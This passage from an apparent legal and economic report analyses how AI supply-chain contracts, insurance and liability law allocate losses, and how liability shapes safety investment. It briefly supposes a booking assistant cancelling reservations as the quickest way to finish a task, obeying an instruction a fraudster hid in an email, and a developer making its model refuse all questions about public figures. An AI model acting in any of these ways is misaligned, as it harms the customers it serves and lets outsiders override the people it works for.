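The table compares four sets of terms. It uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. A newer version took effect in January 2026, and according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, it keeps the liability cap, the customer indemnity and the power to suspend customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on its Claude models. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, publishes service terms that supplement a separate customer agreement. The Apache License 2.0 is a general software licence that many developers use to release open-weight models.

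| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Neither party is the other's agent | No clause | Left to the customer agreement | Anyone who adds a warranty does so only on their own behalf |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims, for listed AI services | None |
| Exclusions include | Changes by others; the customer's application | Changes by the customer; the customer's inputs | Infringing inputs | Not applicable |
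| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach | Claims related to its inputs or to forbidden uses | Left to the customer agreement | Only for claims caused by a warranty it adds |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, but no cap on indemnities | 12 months' fees, but no cap on indemnities | 12 months' fees for test services; otherwise left to the customer agreement | No liability unless the law requires it or the developer agrees in writing |
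| Usage rules | Yes, with suspension for breach | Yes, with suspension for breach | Yes, usually with two business days to remove forbidden content | None |
| Audits and information | Customer may request a security audit report once a year | Customer must answer reasonable questions about its use | Customer must provide material to verify compliance | None |
| Reporting problems | Customer reports unauthorised access | Customer reports a compromised account or an attack | Customer helps trace problems it may have caused | None |

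The suppliers' indemnities cover claims such as a publisher's allegation that a model copied its text, so none of them would help with the wrongful cancellations. The customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI is much broader and covers any outsider's claim related to an application the customer built with the API. A platform vendor on these terms might have to reimburse whatever the travellers or the dialysis patient recovered from OpenAI. California law governs most of these agreements outside Europe, and the vendor could reply that California courts hesitate to make one company pay for another's active negligence unless the contract clearly requires it.

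Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity. They indemnify it against claims related to their inputs or to uses that its policies forbid, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. A traveller's message to the booking assistant is an input, so Anthropic might still argue that the indemnity covers a claim over a misread message.

Fine-tuning can reduce a customer's protection. OpenAI's *Business Terms* expressly excluded claims arising from fine-tuning by anyone except OpenAI. The May 2025 Services Agreement, which replaced them, excludes "modification" by others. This probably includes fine-tuning, but is less clear when a customer uses OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add an indemnity for infringing output but withdraw it if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files, which suggests that the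 indemnity can cover fine-tuned models. The customer also loses this indemnity if it ignored or switched off a relevant safety feature, or modified the output.

A cloud provider's indemnity can depend on which model the customer selects. Google Cloud's list of indemnified services includes generally available versions of Google's own models, such as Gemini and Veo. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a third-party model may come with its developer's own licence. A vendor that switches models within the same cloud account should therefore check whether it still has an indemnity.

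A company that builds on an Apache-licensed model can claim against almost nobody under the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, adds a usage policy and requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Meta can therefore claim, at least on paper, from thousands of companies it has never dealt with, though many of them could not pay a large judgment.

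Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main agreement requires the developer to tell customers when it discovers a fault in a model. OpenAI must give notice if an update materially reduces what its service can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. If a new version misreads some dates but is better at everything else, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it need not give notice. The yearly audit report concerns security, so it would not reveal the fault either. A vendor that wants warnings about known faults, or access to the developer's records after an accident, has to negotiate for them.

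There is little good evidence on how typical these terms are. The online reference site stateofai.pages.dev cites a March 2025 count by TermScout, a contract-rating company, and CodeX, a Stanford University centre. In that count, 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33 per cent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17 per cent promised that their product would match its documentation. OpenAI does all three, which would make its terms more generous than most. But the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many vendors were sampled and what they sold. The site also lists Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, whereas Anthropic's terms now set it at 12 months' fees.

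### Disclaiming control while keeping it

OpenAI's agreement states that the parties "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". That label does not determine whether an agency relationship exists, and other clauses give OpenAI considerable power over its customers. OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend a user, and can suspend that user directly if the customer does not act promptly. It can also change its policies during the contract, usually with 30 days' notice if the change matters to the customer. If OpenAI expects an infringement claim over its service, the customer must follow its reasonable instructions to replace, modify or stop using that service.

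A claimant would have only a weak argument that the customer's duty to follow OpenAI's instructions resembles an agent's duty to follow a principal's interim instructions, because the clause covers only OpenAI's own service and one type of legal claim. Under the reasoning in *Patterson*, a court would probably want evidence that OpenAI also controlled the relevant part of the customer's daily business. Anthropic's terms have no clause denying agency, but this does not make Anthropic anyone's agent or principal.

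The same powers could be more damaging to a developer in a negligence case, where control over the risk can help establish a duty of care, as it did in *Garcia*. Suppose a hospital repeatedly warns the developer that the transport assistant is cancelling patients' rides, and the developer has a contractual right to suspend the assistant but does nothing. Its agreement with the vendor may disclaim an agency relationship, but the right to suspend is evidence that the developer could have prevented the next injury.

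Clauses about AI agents usually emphasise the customer's control instead. Under OpenAI's terms for agentic features, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the software, must supervise it appropriately, and are responsible for what it does on their behalf. According to ConductAtlas's automated summary of Google Cloud's October 2026 terms, Google has extended its usage restrictions and the customer's indemnity to cover AI agents. These terms are reasonable for a mistake in the settings, such as letting the booking assistant cancel without approval. They are harder to justify when the mistake comes from the model's weights, which the customer cannot inspect or correct.

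### Why the injured person can ignore these terms

An indemnity or liability cap agreed between two companies does not reduce what an injured person can claim from either of them. If the vendor's contract with the hospital caps its liability at $150,000, the dialysis patient can still sue the vendor for $2 million, because she never agreed to the cap. Outsiders have no rights under OpenAI's agreement, but the patient's negligence claim does not depend on it. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive expressly bars manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person.

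A developer could try to limit claims from a product's users by making them accept its own terms, but it often has no contract with them. For example, under xAI's terms for companies that bundle its models with their own software, xAI has no direct contract with those companies' users, and so no agreement that could limit the users' claims. The terms instead make each company responsible to xAI for its users, which gives xAI a claim against the company.

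Even between the companies, the law limits liability caps. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, so a supplier that deliberately harmed its customer could not rely on a cap of 12 months' fees.

Contracts can also split related disputes between court and arbitration. OpenAI and Anthropic both require arbitration of most disputes with customers, but the travellers would normally sue the vendor in court. The vendor could lose twice if a jury found it negligent for using an unreliable model and an arbitrator then decided that the model had worked properly.

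### What the travel company's indemnity is worth

In the booking example, the travel company owes the travellers $400,000 under several liability, for its 40 per cent of the fault. Suppose the platform vendor has promised to indemnify the travel company against customers' claims about the assistant, up to $150,000, and the promise clearly covers the travel company's own negligence. The vendor pays $150,000, and the travel company bears the remaining $250,000.

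Most indemnities have exclusions. This one might exclude claims "to the extent" that they arise from the travel company's own settings, such as the instruction to "clear unconfirmed bookings". The table is based on the assumption that the exclusion reduces the claim before the cap applies.

| Situation | Vendor pays the travel company | Travel company bears |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion applies | $150,000 | $250,000 |
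| Settings account for $200,000 of the claim | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Settings account for $300,000 of the claim | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Exclusion removes the whole claim | $0 | $400,000 |
| No exclusion, but the vendor is insolvent and pays creditors 20 cents per dollar | $30,000 | $370,000 |

Excluding half the claim makes no difference here, because the remaining $200,000 still exceeds the cap. The wording can matter more than the percentage, because some exclusions remove any claim that would not have arisen "but for" something the customer did. The assistant could not have cancelled anything without access to the reservation system, so the vendor could argue that such an exclusion removes the whole claim.

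The wording of the contract also affects when the vendor must pay. Under California's default rules, a promise to indemnify against "liability" takes effect once the travel company becomes liable, while a promise to indemnify against "damages" generally requires the company to pay the travellers first. A company with only $200,000 in the bank might be unable to pay them. Expressly requiring the vendor to pay claims directly would avoid this problem.

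Other contracts may leave the vendor paying far more than its share of the fault. The jury assigned it 20 per cent, or $200,000, and the indemnity to the travel company adds $150,000. If the vendor has also given the model developer an indemnity like OpenAI's, and it covers the developer's $100,000 share, the vendor's total reaches $450,000, or 45 per cent of the travellers' loss. The developer's intellectual property indemnity would not reimburse the vendor, and a claim for breach of contract could recover no more than a year's fees, perhaps $60,000. A small vendor could become insolvent, which would make its indemnity to the travel company nearly worthless.

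Under joint and several liability, a broad cap can also reduce the contribution one company recovers from another. If the travel company had paid the travellers the full $1 million, it could normally claim contribution of $200,000 from the vendor. But if the $150,000 cap covers every claim between the two companies, in tort as well as contract, it may apply to the contribution and the indemnity combined. The travel company might then recover a total of $150,000 from the vendor.

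### Insurance and the 2026 exclusions

Insurance may cover losses that the contracts leave with a company. General liability insurance mainly covers physical injury and property damage, along with certain other wrongs such as defamation. It would normally cover the dialysis patient's injury. The travellers lost only money, so the companies would rely on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses caused by mistakes in a company's services.

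In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar wrongs if they arise from generative AI. A narrower version keeps cover for physical injury and property damage. Two hospitals using the same AI assistant may therefore have different cover.

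The cause of the failure could decide whether an exclusion applies. If the language model misread the patient's treatment date, her injury probably arose from generative AI. If the model read the date correctly but the vendor's harness sent a cancellation meant for another patient, the vendor could argue that ordinary software caused the injury. The insurer would reply that the harness was part of an AI product, and courts often read "arising out of" broadly.

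The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for errors-and-omissions and some other policies, that removes coverage for any actual or alleged use of AI. An insurer could use it to deny a claim over the wrongful cancellations no matter which component failed. If the travel company's policy had a $100,000 deductible, the amount the company must pay itself, the insurer would pay $150,000 of the $250,000 that remains after the vendor's indemnity, but with an AI exclusion the travel company would pay the full $250,000.

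An indemnity may also be uninsured. Many policies exclude liability that a company has only because it accepted it by contract. The vendor's insurer might therefore pay the $200,000 that the jury assigned to the vendor but refuse to pay the $150,000 that the vendor promised the travel company. A certificate showing that the vendor has insurance may not list these exclusions, so a deployer that relies on the indemnity needs to check the policy itself.

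An insurer willing to cover AI has reason to ask each company different questions. It would want to know what a deployer lets its assistant do without approval and how quickly an employee can stop it. For a platform vendor, the important records include tests of each update, activity logs and the indemnities it has given customers. A fine-tuner should be able to explain where its training examples came from and show how the model behaved before and after fine-tuning.

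The developer is the hardest of the four to insure, because one fault in its model could produce claims from thousands of products in the same week. Insurers usually rely on only a few of their customers having accidents at the same time. An underwriter would therefore need to know how many businesses use the same version of the model, how many of those it already insures, and whether the developer can quickly restore an earlier version.

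## How the allocation of liability affects investment in safer models

Indemnities and insurance determine who pays after an accident. The prospect of paying also affects what companies do beforehand, including how much a developer spends on testing and correcting its model. If a model's mistakes cost only other companies money, the developer has less reason to prevent them.

### Who can prevent the harm

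Economists usually judge a liability rule by the combined cost of precautions and the accidents that still happen. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. Without precautions, the chance of an accident is 15 per cent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the chance to 10 per cent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and reduces it to 8 per cent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best because high care costs another 3 and reduces the expected loss by only 2. A company will choose moderate care if it has to pay for every accident, but will take no care if it never has to pay.

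If only one company can prevent the harm, it should be liable, but in a supply chain several companies usually can. In the booking example, the developer can correct the way its model reads dates, the vendor can stop its harness from repeating commands, and the travel company can have an employee approve cancellations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies Shavell's approach to AI, concludes that each company able to reduce the harm needs to face some liability, or it will invest too little. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is a partial exception, because it also covers component makers.

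Even without liability, a developer might invest in safety if its customers would pay more for a safer model. Shavell shows that this works when customers can tell how risky each company's product is. If they can't, a company gains nothing by spending more on safety. He expects business customers to be better judges of risk than consumers, because they buy repeatedly and in large quantities. A deployer is probably a worse judge than most business customers, since it cannot inspect the model's weights and the developer may replace the model a few months later.

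Negligence is a poor guide to how much safety research a developer should do. A court would have to decide whether the research was promising enough at the time to justify its cost. Shavell points out that a company unsure of the standard may do too much research, while a company that thinks the court will never learn of a research opportunity may ignore it. Starting the research can also create the evidence that the opportunity existed. For example, a developer that briefly studied its model's mistakes with dates might help a claimant prove that it should have studied them for longer. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court does not have to judge the research.

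### When vicarious liability helps

Vicarious liability is most useful when the company that caused the harm cannot pay for it. Suppose a fine-tuner has $1 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $11 million of harm. If it alone is liable, its expected cost is $10,000 a year, but the expected harm is $110,000. As Sykes explains in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), the fine-tuner and the company that hired it can share the other $100,000 as extra profit, for instance through a lower price. Making the hirer liable as well removes that advantage. Sykes uses "agent" in the economists' broad sense, so his argument is not limited to legal agency.

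The hirer must also be able to influence the risk. If it can easily check whether a test has been run, it can require the test and withhold payment until the fine-tuner has run it. If it learns only whether an accident happened, it has to rely on rewards and penalties, and penalties have little effect on a fine-tuner that is already insolvent.

Shavell contrasts a large construction firm that hires a small plumbing company with a homeowner who hires a national pest-control firm. The construction firm has more money than the plumbers and can supervise them, while the homeowner has less money than the pest-control firm and probably can't judge its work. The travel company's relationship with the model developer is much like the homeowner's with the pest-control firm. Even if a court found that the developer was the travel company's agent, vicarious liability would add a smaller, less informed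 defendant and could even make accidents more likely. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, cites Sykes's warning that an agent may take less care if a principal that cannot monitor it shares liability.

The legal test for vicarious liability can also discourage useful supervision. *Beyond master-servant*, a book chapter, argues that because organisations are liable for their employees but not for independent contractors, they avoid directly controlling the people they hire, even where control would be the best way to prevent harm. They also have a reason to hire contractors that could not pay a judgment. A developer aware of *Patterson* might limit itself to a general usage policy and stay out of its customers' daily decisions, even though its engineers might be the first to notice a customer using the model dangerously.

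Monitoring helps a company prevent wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence that can be used against it if something goes wrong, so a company facing vicarious liability may prefer not to monitor. The remedies Kraakman discusses include a legal privilege for internal audits and a rule that penalises companies for failing to monitor. A privilege encourages testing but can deprive claimants of the results, as it did with Workday's bias tests.

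The same considerations affect how companies at fault should share a loss. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party can monitor the others, as a main contractor can monitor its subcontractors, and proportionate liability where the parties act independently. Joint and several liability therefore suits a platform vendor that chose its fine-tuner and can test the fine-tuner's work. It is harder to justify for a developer with thousands of API customers it does not know.

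### When contracts undo the legal allocation

If the vendor and the travel company could each pay any judgment against them, and contracts cost nothing to negotiate or enforce, it would make little difference which company the law made liable. The liable company could obtain an indemnity from the other, and Sykes expects them to reach much the same arrangement either way.

Those conditions often fail in AI supply chains. A small deployer has to accept the developer's standard terms, and a liability cap of 12 months' fees may prevent it from recovering most of its loss. A dispute over a small loss may cost more than it is worth. Sykes cites evidence that principals rarely use their right to reimbursement from their agents. However, that evidence dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and a software company is usually more worth suing than an employee. The legal allocation of liability therefore matters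 most for small companies and for losses too large for someone in the chain to pay.

### A fix that no deployer would buy alone

Suppose 100 deployers use the same model, and each expects to lose $10,000 a year through its mistakes. The developer could halve those losses by spending $300,000 a year, which would save the deployers $500,000 in total. The spending is worthwhile overall, but each deployer would save only $5,000, so none would pay for it alone. If all 100 contributed $3,000, each would be $2,000 better off, but each would do better still by letting the others pay.

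*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar problem with checking the work of AI systems. A deployer that checks carefully pays the full cost, while other companies benefit from the resulting tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge. If deployers also bear only a fraction of the harm when a check fails, they will check even less.

The developer can solve part of the problem by charging more for the improved model. It will make the fix if lower liability and higher prices together cover the $300,000 cost, which is 60 per cent of the $500,000 saving. If courts made it pay 10 per cent of the losses, the share of fault that the jury gave the developer in the booking example, the fix would reduce its liability by $50,000. It would have to recover the other $250,000 through its prices, or $2,500 from each deployer. Each deployer would save $4,500, so it should be willing to pay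 if it believed that the model had improved.

A developer that bears more liability may still have to share the savings from a safer model with its customers. Suppose it bears the full $1 million of expected losses and includes them in its prices. A fix costing $300,000 would reduce its liability by $500,000, but customers who know this may demand lower prices. If they negotiate away half the saving, the developer keeps $250,000 and loses $50,000 by making the fix. It would keep the whole saving if long contracts had already fixed its prices, or if customers did not know that the risk had fallen. Liability may therefore have the greatest effect where customers know least about safety, which is also where the developer has the least market incentive to invest in it.

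A fix made by deployers is sometimes better than one made upstream. If each deployer could achieve the same reduction with a check costing $2,000, the total would be $200,000, and deployers that bore their own losses would each have good reason to pay for it. The figures also leave out harm that no company expects to pay for. If uncompensated customers lose a further $1 million a year and the developer's fix halves that too, it prevents another $500,000 of harm that none of the companies has a financial reason to count.

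### How a safety standard can backfire

The deployers in that example only paid or refused to pay. In practice, a downstream company may do more or less safety work of its own depending on what the developer does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, modelled this kind of interaction for a model's performance. A developer and a specialist, such as a fine-tuner, first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the model to a certain level of performance. Depending on its costs and revenue, the specialist improves the model further, sells it as it is, or does not use it.

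In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a regulator can also set a minimum level of safety for either company. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety, and the companies' payoffs are:

- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety level the developer reaches, and β₁ is the final level. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the developer receives a share δ of it. The cost coefficients c₀ and c₁ each multiply a squared term, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

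Let r = 2, δ = 0.5 and both costs be 1, so that each company's revenue equals the final safety level. The specialist will add 0.5 to whatever safety level it receives, because any further improvement would cost more than it earns. The developer also contributes 0.5 for the same reason, so final safety is 1.0.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below its current level of 1.0. The developer can then invest nothing, because the specialist must bring the product to 0.9 by itself. That costs the specialist 0.81 and earns it 0.90, so it stays in business with a payoff of 0.09. The developer's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.90, and final safety falls to 0.9. If the regulator also requires the developer to reach 0.5, final safety returns to 1.0.

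| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The fourth row shows that a strict enough standard applied to the specialist alone does raise safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist from leaving. In the last row, final safety is the same, but both companies do better than without regulation.

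The two companies could not have achieved this with an informal promise. If the developer raised its contribution to 0.6, the specialist would do best by stopping at 1.1, which would leave the developer with a payoff of 0.74, slightly less than before. Regulation makes each company's commitment credible to the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

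The table is an illustration with δ fixed at 0.5. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any fixed δ between 0 and 1, at least one standard set for the specialist below the unregulated safety level will backfire. In an example with a standard of 0.49 and unregulated safety of 0.5, they found that the standard also backfired when the companies negotiated δ after learning it.

Negotiation can prevent it in other cases. With the 0.9 standard in the table, suppose the companies choose the δ that maximises the product of their payoffs, a common model of bargaining. The developer then gets just under 20 per cent of the revenue. With so small a share, it gains more from raising final safety than from leaving all the work to the specialist. It therefore contributes about 0.2 and the specialist adds about 0.8, which keeps final safety at 1.0.

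### A model with competing deployers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about minimum standards. It analyses a market in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The developer first chooses how much safety work to do, then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies add safety work of their own and compete for customers. In the main version of the analysis, only the companies pay for accidents, but the developer still benefits from safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

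Each downstream company has a target for total safety work, k_m, and does only what the developer has left undone:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here n is the amount of the developer's safety data, and ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how useful that data is for the company's own task. If the developer does less, the companies make up the difference, but they do nothing if it exceeds the target by itself.

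Competition generally makes downstream companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The developer may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. With a flat subscription fee, its share depends on its bargaining power. If the developer can claim half the gain from each deal and ρ is 0.5, it will collect about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the other companies are still adding their own.

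In that situation, the developer's underinvestment makes safety more expensive, because each of the other companies repeats work that the developer could have done once for all of them. Those companies still reach their safety target, so final safety falls only if the developer would otherwise have exceeded that target.

A developer's incentive to invest in safety also depends on how many customers it has. In the earlier example, a developer that recovered half the saving from 100 deployers would get $250,000 and would not make the $300,000 fix. With 120 deployers, it would break even.

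In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce total safety work, whether they apply to the developer or to downstream companies. A standard for downstream companies has no effect if it is below their target, while a higher one increases the total without making the developer do less. But a very strict standard may lead companies not to use the developer's model, or drive the developer out of the market.

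### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' assumptions about costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The assumption about costs explains why a weak standard backfires in Laufer's model but has no effect in Tsoy's. In Laufer's model without regulation, the specialist adds 0.5 whatever the developer does, so if the developer stopped investing, final safety and its own revenue would fall by half. The standard forces the specialist to make up most of the shortfall, which lets the developer stop investing at little cost to itself. In Tsoy's model, the companies would make up the shortfall anyway, so a standard below their target gives the developer no new opportunity to stop investing.

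The timing of the negotiations matters when the developer does most of the safety work. In Laufer's model, the developer agrees its share of the revenue before it invests, and keeps that share however much safety work it leaves to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates after it invests, when a customer that expects to spend more on safety will offer a lower fee. Competition probably matters less, because even a single downstream company with the costs in Tsoy's model would have a safety target and make up any shortfall.

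Real supply chains have features of both models. A large customer may negotiate its fee, as Tsoy assumes, but a small deployer pays a list price that does not depend on its own safety costs. Whether a downstream company can make up for the developer's neglect depends on the fault. A vendor can add a check for common date formats fairly easily. But if the original training has left a model prone to misbehave after fine-tuning, a fine-tuner may have no practical way to correct it, and the developer's actions then matter as much as in Laufer's model.

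### What happens when the developer is liable

Laufer's results, and most of Tsoy's, concern minimum standards rather than liability, but an appendix to Tsoy's paper makes the developer liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the downstream companies' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety investment and profits stay the same. This resembles Sykes's argument that contracts can undo the legal allocation of liability. It also depends on similar conditions, namely that the companies can pay what they owe and that they negotiate both the fee and the customer's safety work.

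New liability, on top of what the companies already owe, can increase or reduce safety investment. In Tsoy's model, the most a customer would pay for the product is 1, a + w covers running costs and the cost of accidents that safety training cannot prevent, and b measures the costs that training can reduce. Investment rises with (1 − a − w)b, so new liability increases investment if it adds only to b and reduces it if it adds only to a + w.

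Suppose a + w is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so the product is 0.0100. If the new liability adds 0.01 to both the unavoidable costs and b, the product rises to 0.0147 and the companies invest more. If it adds 0.1 to the unavoidable costs but only 0.001 to b, the product falls to 0.0084 and they invest less. Paying for accidents that nobody can prevent makes the business smaller, which reduces the return on preventing other accidents. A fall in safety investment does not by itself show that the liability was a mistake, because a smaller business may still be better for society if the business causes more harm than its customers gain.

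Both models are more useful for showing how a rule might fail than for predicting how much any developer would spend. They leave out insolvency, which is the main reason for vicarious liability, and assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce a standard perfectly. Tsoy also assumes that the downstream companies are alike and that the foundation model does not transform their industry. He excludes catastrophic harm and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data.

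### Evidence that liability changes safety work

Research on other products gives mixed support to the idea that liability makes products safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, and that liability can encourage or discourage innovation depending on its level.

There is little direct evidence from AI developers. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes a joint statement that Character Technologies and the plaintiffs' law firm issued when they settled *Garcia*. The statement credits the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers. This is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused those steps, because the two sides wrote it together after settling and the company also had other reasons to act. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress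 does* (2026) reports that claims about chatbots and suicide have alarmed politicians in both parties. It also predicts that court rulings could force companies to tighten their safeguards.

The EU's directive may eventually provide a better test, because researchers could compare developers' spending and accident rates before and after it takes effect. But most large developers sell the same models worldwide, so there may be no unaffected group to compare them with.

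Any such study would also need to separate visible product safety from alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues what its makers and users intend. Age checks, warnings and filters are visible, and a claimant's lawyer can easily argue that a company should have had them. They may prevent serious harm without changing what the model tends to do. If the booking assistant sometimes cancels reservations because that is the quickest way to finish a task, the vendor could limit it to 20 cancellations an hour, which would reduce customers' losses without making the model better aligned.

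Liability can still encourage work on alignment when misalignment causes frequent, traceable losses. A developer that pays for wrongful cancellations may find it cheaper to correct the model than to keep adding restrictions. The incentive is weaker for faults that courts cannot easily detect. Shavell notes that a company may do little about an aspect of its conduct that courts overlook for lack of evidence. Outsiders know much less about a developer's alignment research than about whether its app checks users' ages.

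Liability creates the weakest incentive for precautions that matter only in a disaster, such as the extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in Shavell's example. The incentive is also weak for alignment research meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the developer could not pay for most of the harm, as in Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example.

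## Proposals for changing who answers

In the booking example, the travel company is the easiest of the four companies to sue, but it may have only $200,000 left. The model developer could pay the full $1 million, but the travellers have little chance of making it do so under current American law. Some legal scholars would deal with this by treating the assistant as if it were somebody's employee. Others would use agency law only as a source of ideas, or replace it with new rules about who pays.

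### Treating software as an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that whoever controls an AI system should be liable for the harm it causes, as an employer is for an employee's torts. She does not want courts to recognise software as a person, comparing it to an employee with no money, from whom a victim could never collect anything. The person in control can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim cannot protect herself. Lior also compares AI systems to products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons", and concludes that each comparison leads back to a human who controls the system and has to pay.

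The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would also treat a company's AI as its employee, as Brady explains in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis counts an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it.

Both proposals require a court to decide whose employee the software is. Lior borrows the law professor Jack Balkin's example of the Golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. The rabbi is the principal and answers for what the Golem does. But the rabbi both made the Golem and gave it orders, whereas in the booking example the developer and fine-tuner made the model, the vendor runs it, and the travel company tells it what to do.

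Lior accepts that an AI system may have several principals. Under her test of control, the travel company comes first, because it can restrict the assistant or switch it off, and the vendor comes second. Diamantis's test probably gives the same result, since the travel company saves on clerks' wages and the vendor earns a fee. The developer also earns money from the assistant's requests, but it has little control over this assistant. Courts already face a similar problem when one company lends an employee to another, and they usually ask which company controlled the work that caused the injury.

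Either proposal would help the dialysis patient more than the travellers. An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee committed a tort, so a court would have to ask whether a human clerk who did what the assistant did would have been negligent. Misreading a date and cancelling a patient's ride would probably be negligent, and the patient could then recover from the hospital without proving that its managers were careless. The travellers lost only money, so they would probably still have to rely on their contract.

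Cheong and colleagues object that an employer is liable only for what employees do within the scope of their employment, and that courts decide this partly by looking for human failings and personal motives. Drunkenness at work, for example, may fall within the scope of a sailor's job but not a truck driver's. Software has no human failings or personal motives, but the lack of motives could simplify the test, because almost everything the assistant did would be within its job. The difficult cases would involve outsiders. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an email and the assistant obeyed it, a court would have to decide whether the assistant was still doing the travel company's work.

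### Objective standards for software without intentions

Some claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape liability by using a model to make the statements.

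*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two solutions. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also ignore intention and ask whether the people and companies behind the program took reasonable care. A company using a program for work that requires a higher standard, such as managing a client's investments, would have to meet that standard. A company could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

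Ayres and Balkin would divide responsibility among several parties rather than choose a single principal. They would hold users responsible for the risks of using AI, designers for careless training, and hosts for offering a program that a reasonable person would know to be unsafe. If one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its role.

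Suppose the booking assistant falsely told customers that a well-known hotel owner had been convicted of fraud. The developer and fine-tuner would have to show reasonable care in choosing training data, and all the companies involved in the design would need to have tested the system and filtered harmful output. The travel company would be responsible for careless use. Little would change for the wrongful cancellations, because negligence and contract claims already do not require proof of intention.

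The usual reason for requiring proof of a speaker's state of mind is that people who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet about things that are true and important. Ayres and Balkin answer that software has no political liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But its developer can be frightened, and might train the model to refuse all questions about public figures. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not protect a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear the speech. This reply only partly answers the objection, because the present rule protects speakers who are merely careless, and that protection benefits their listeners.

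### Using agency law as a guide

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with an AI agent. In one example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it must report back, and whether it may give part of the job to another AI agent. Agency law has long dealt with similar questions about human agents' authority, loyalty and use of subagents.

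A principal can control a human agent by offering a commission, checking the agent's work or going to court. Kolt argues, however, that such incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail when software makes decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a very large scale. He therefore proposes new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means taking account of people other than the user, and visibility means being able to see what AI agents are doing.

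Greater visibility would give the travellers better evidence, such as a record of the model version and instructions behind each cancellation. But these principles would not by themselves make any of the four companies pay.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies the comparison more directly, treating the person or company that delegates a task as the principal. The principal could be negligent in selecting or supervising an AI agent. It could also be vicariously liable, but here the paper assumes that the principal has enough control, which is rare in a supply chain.

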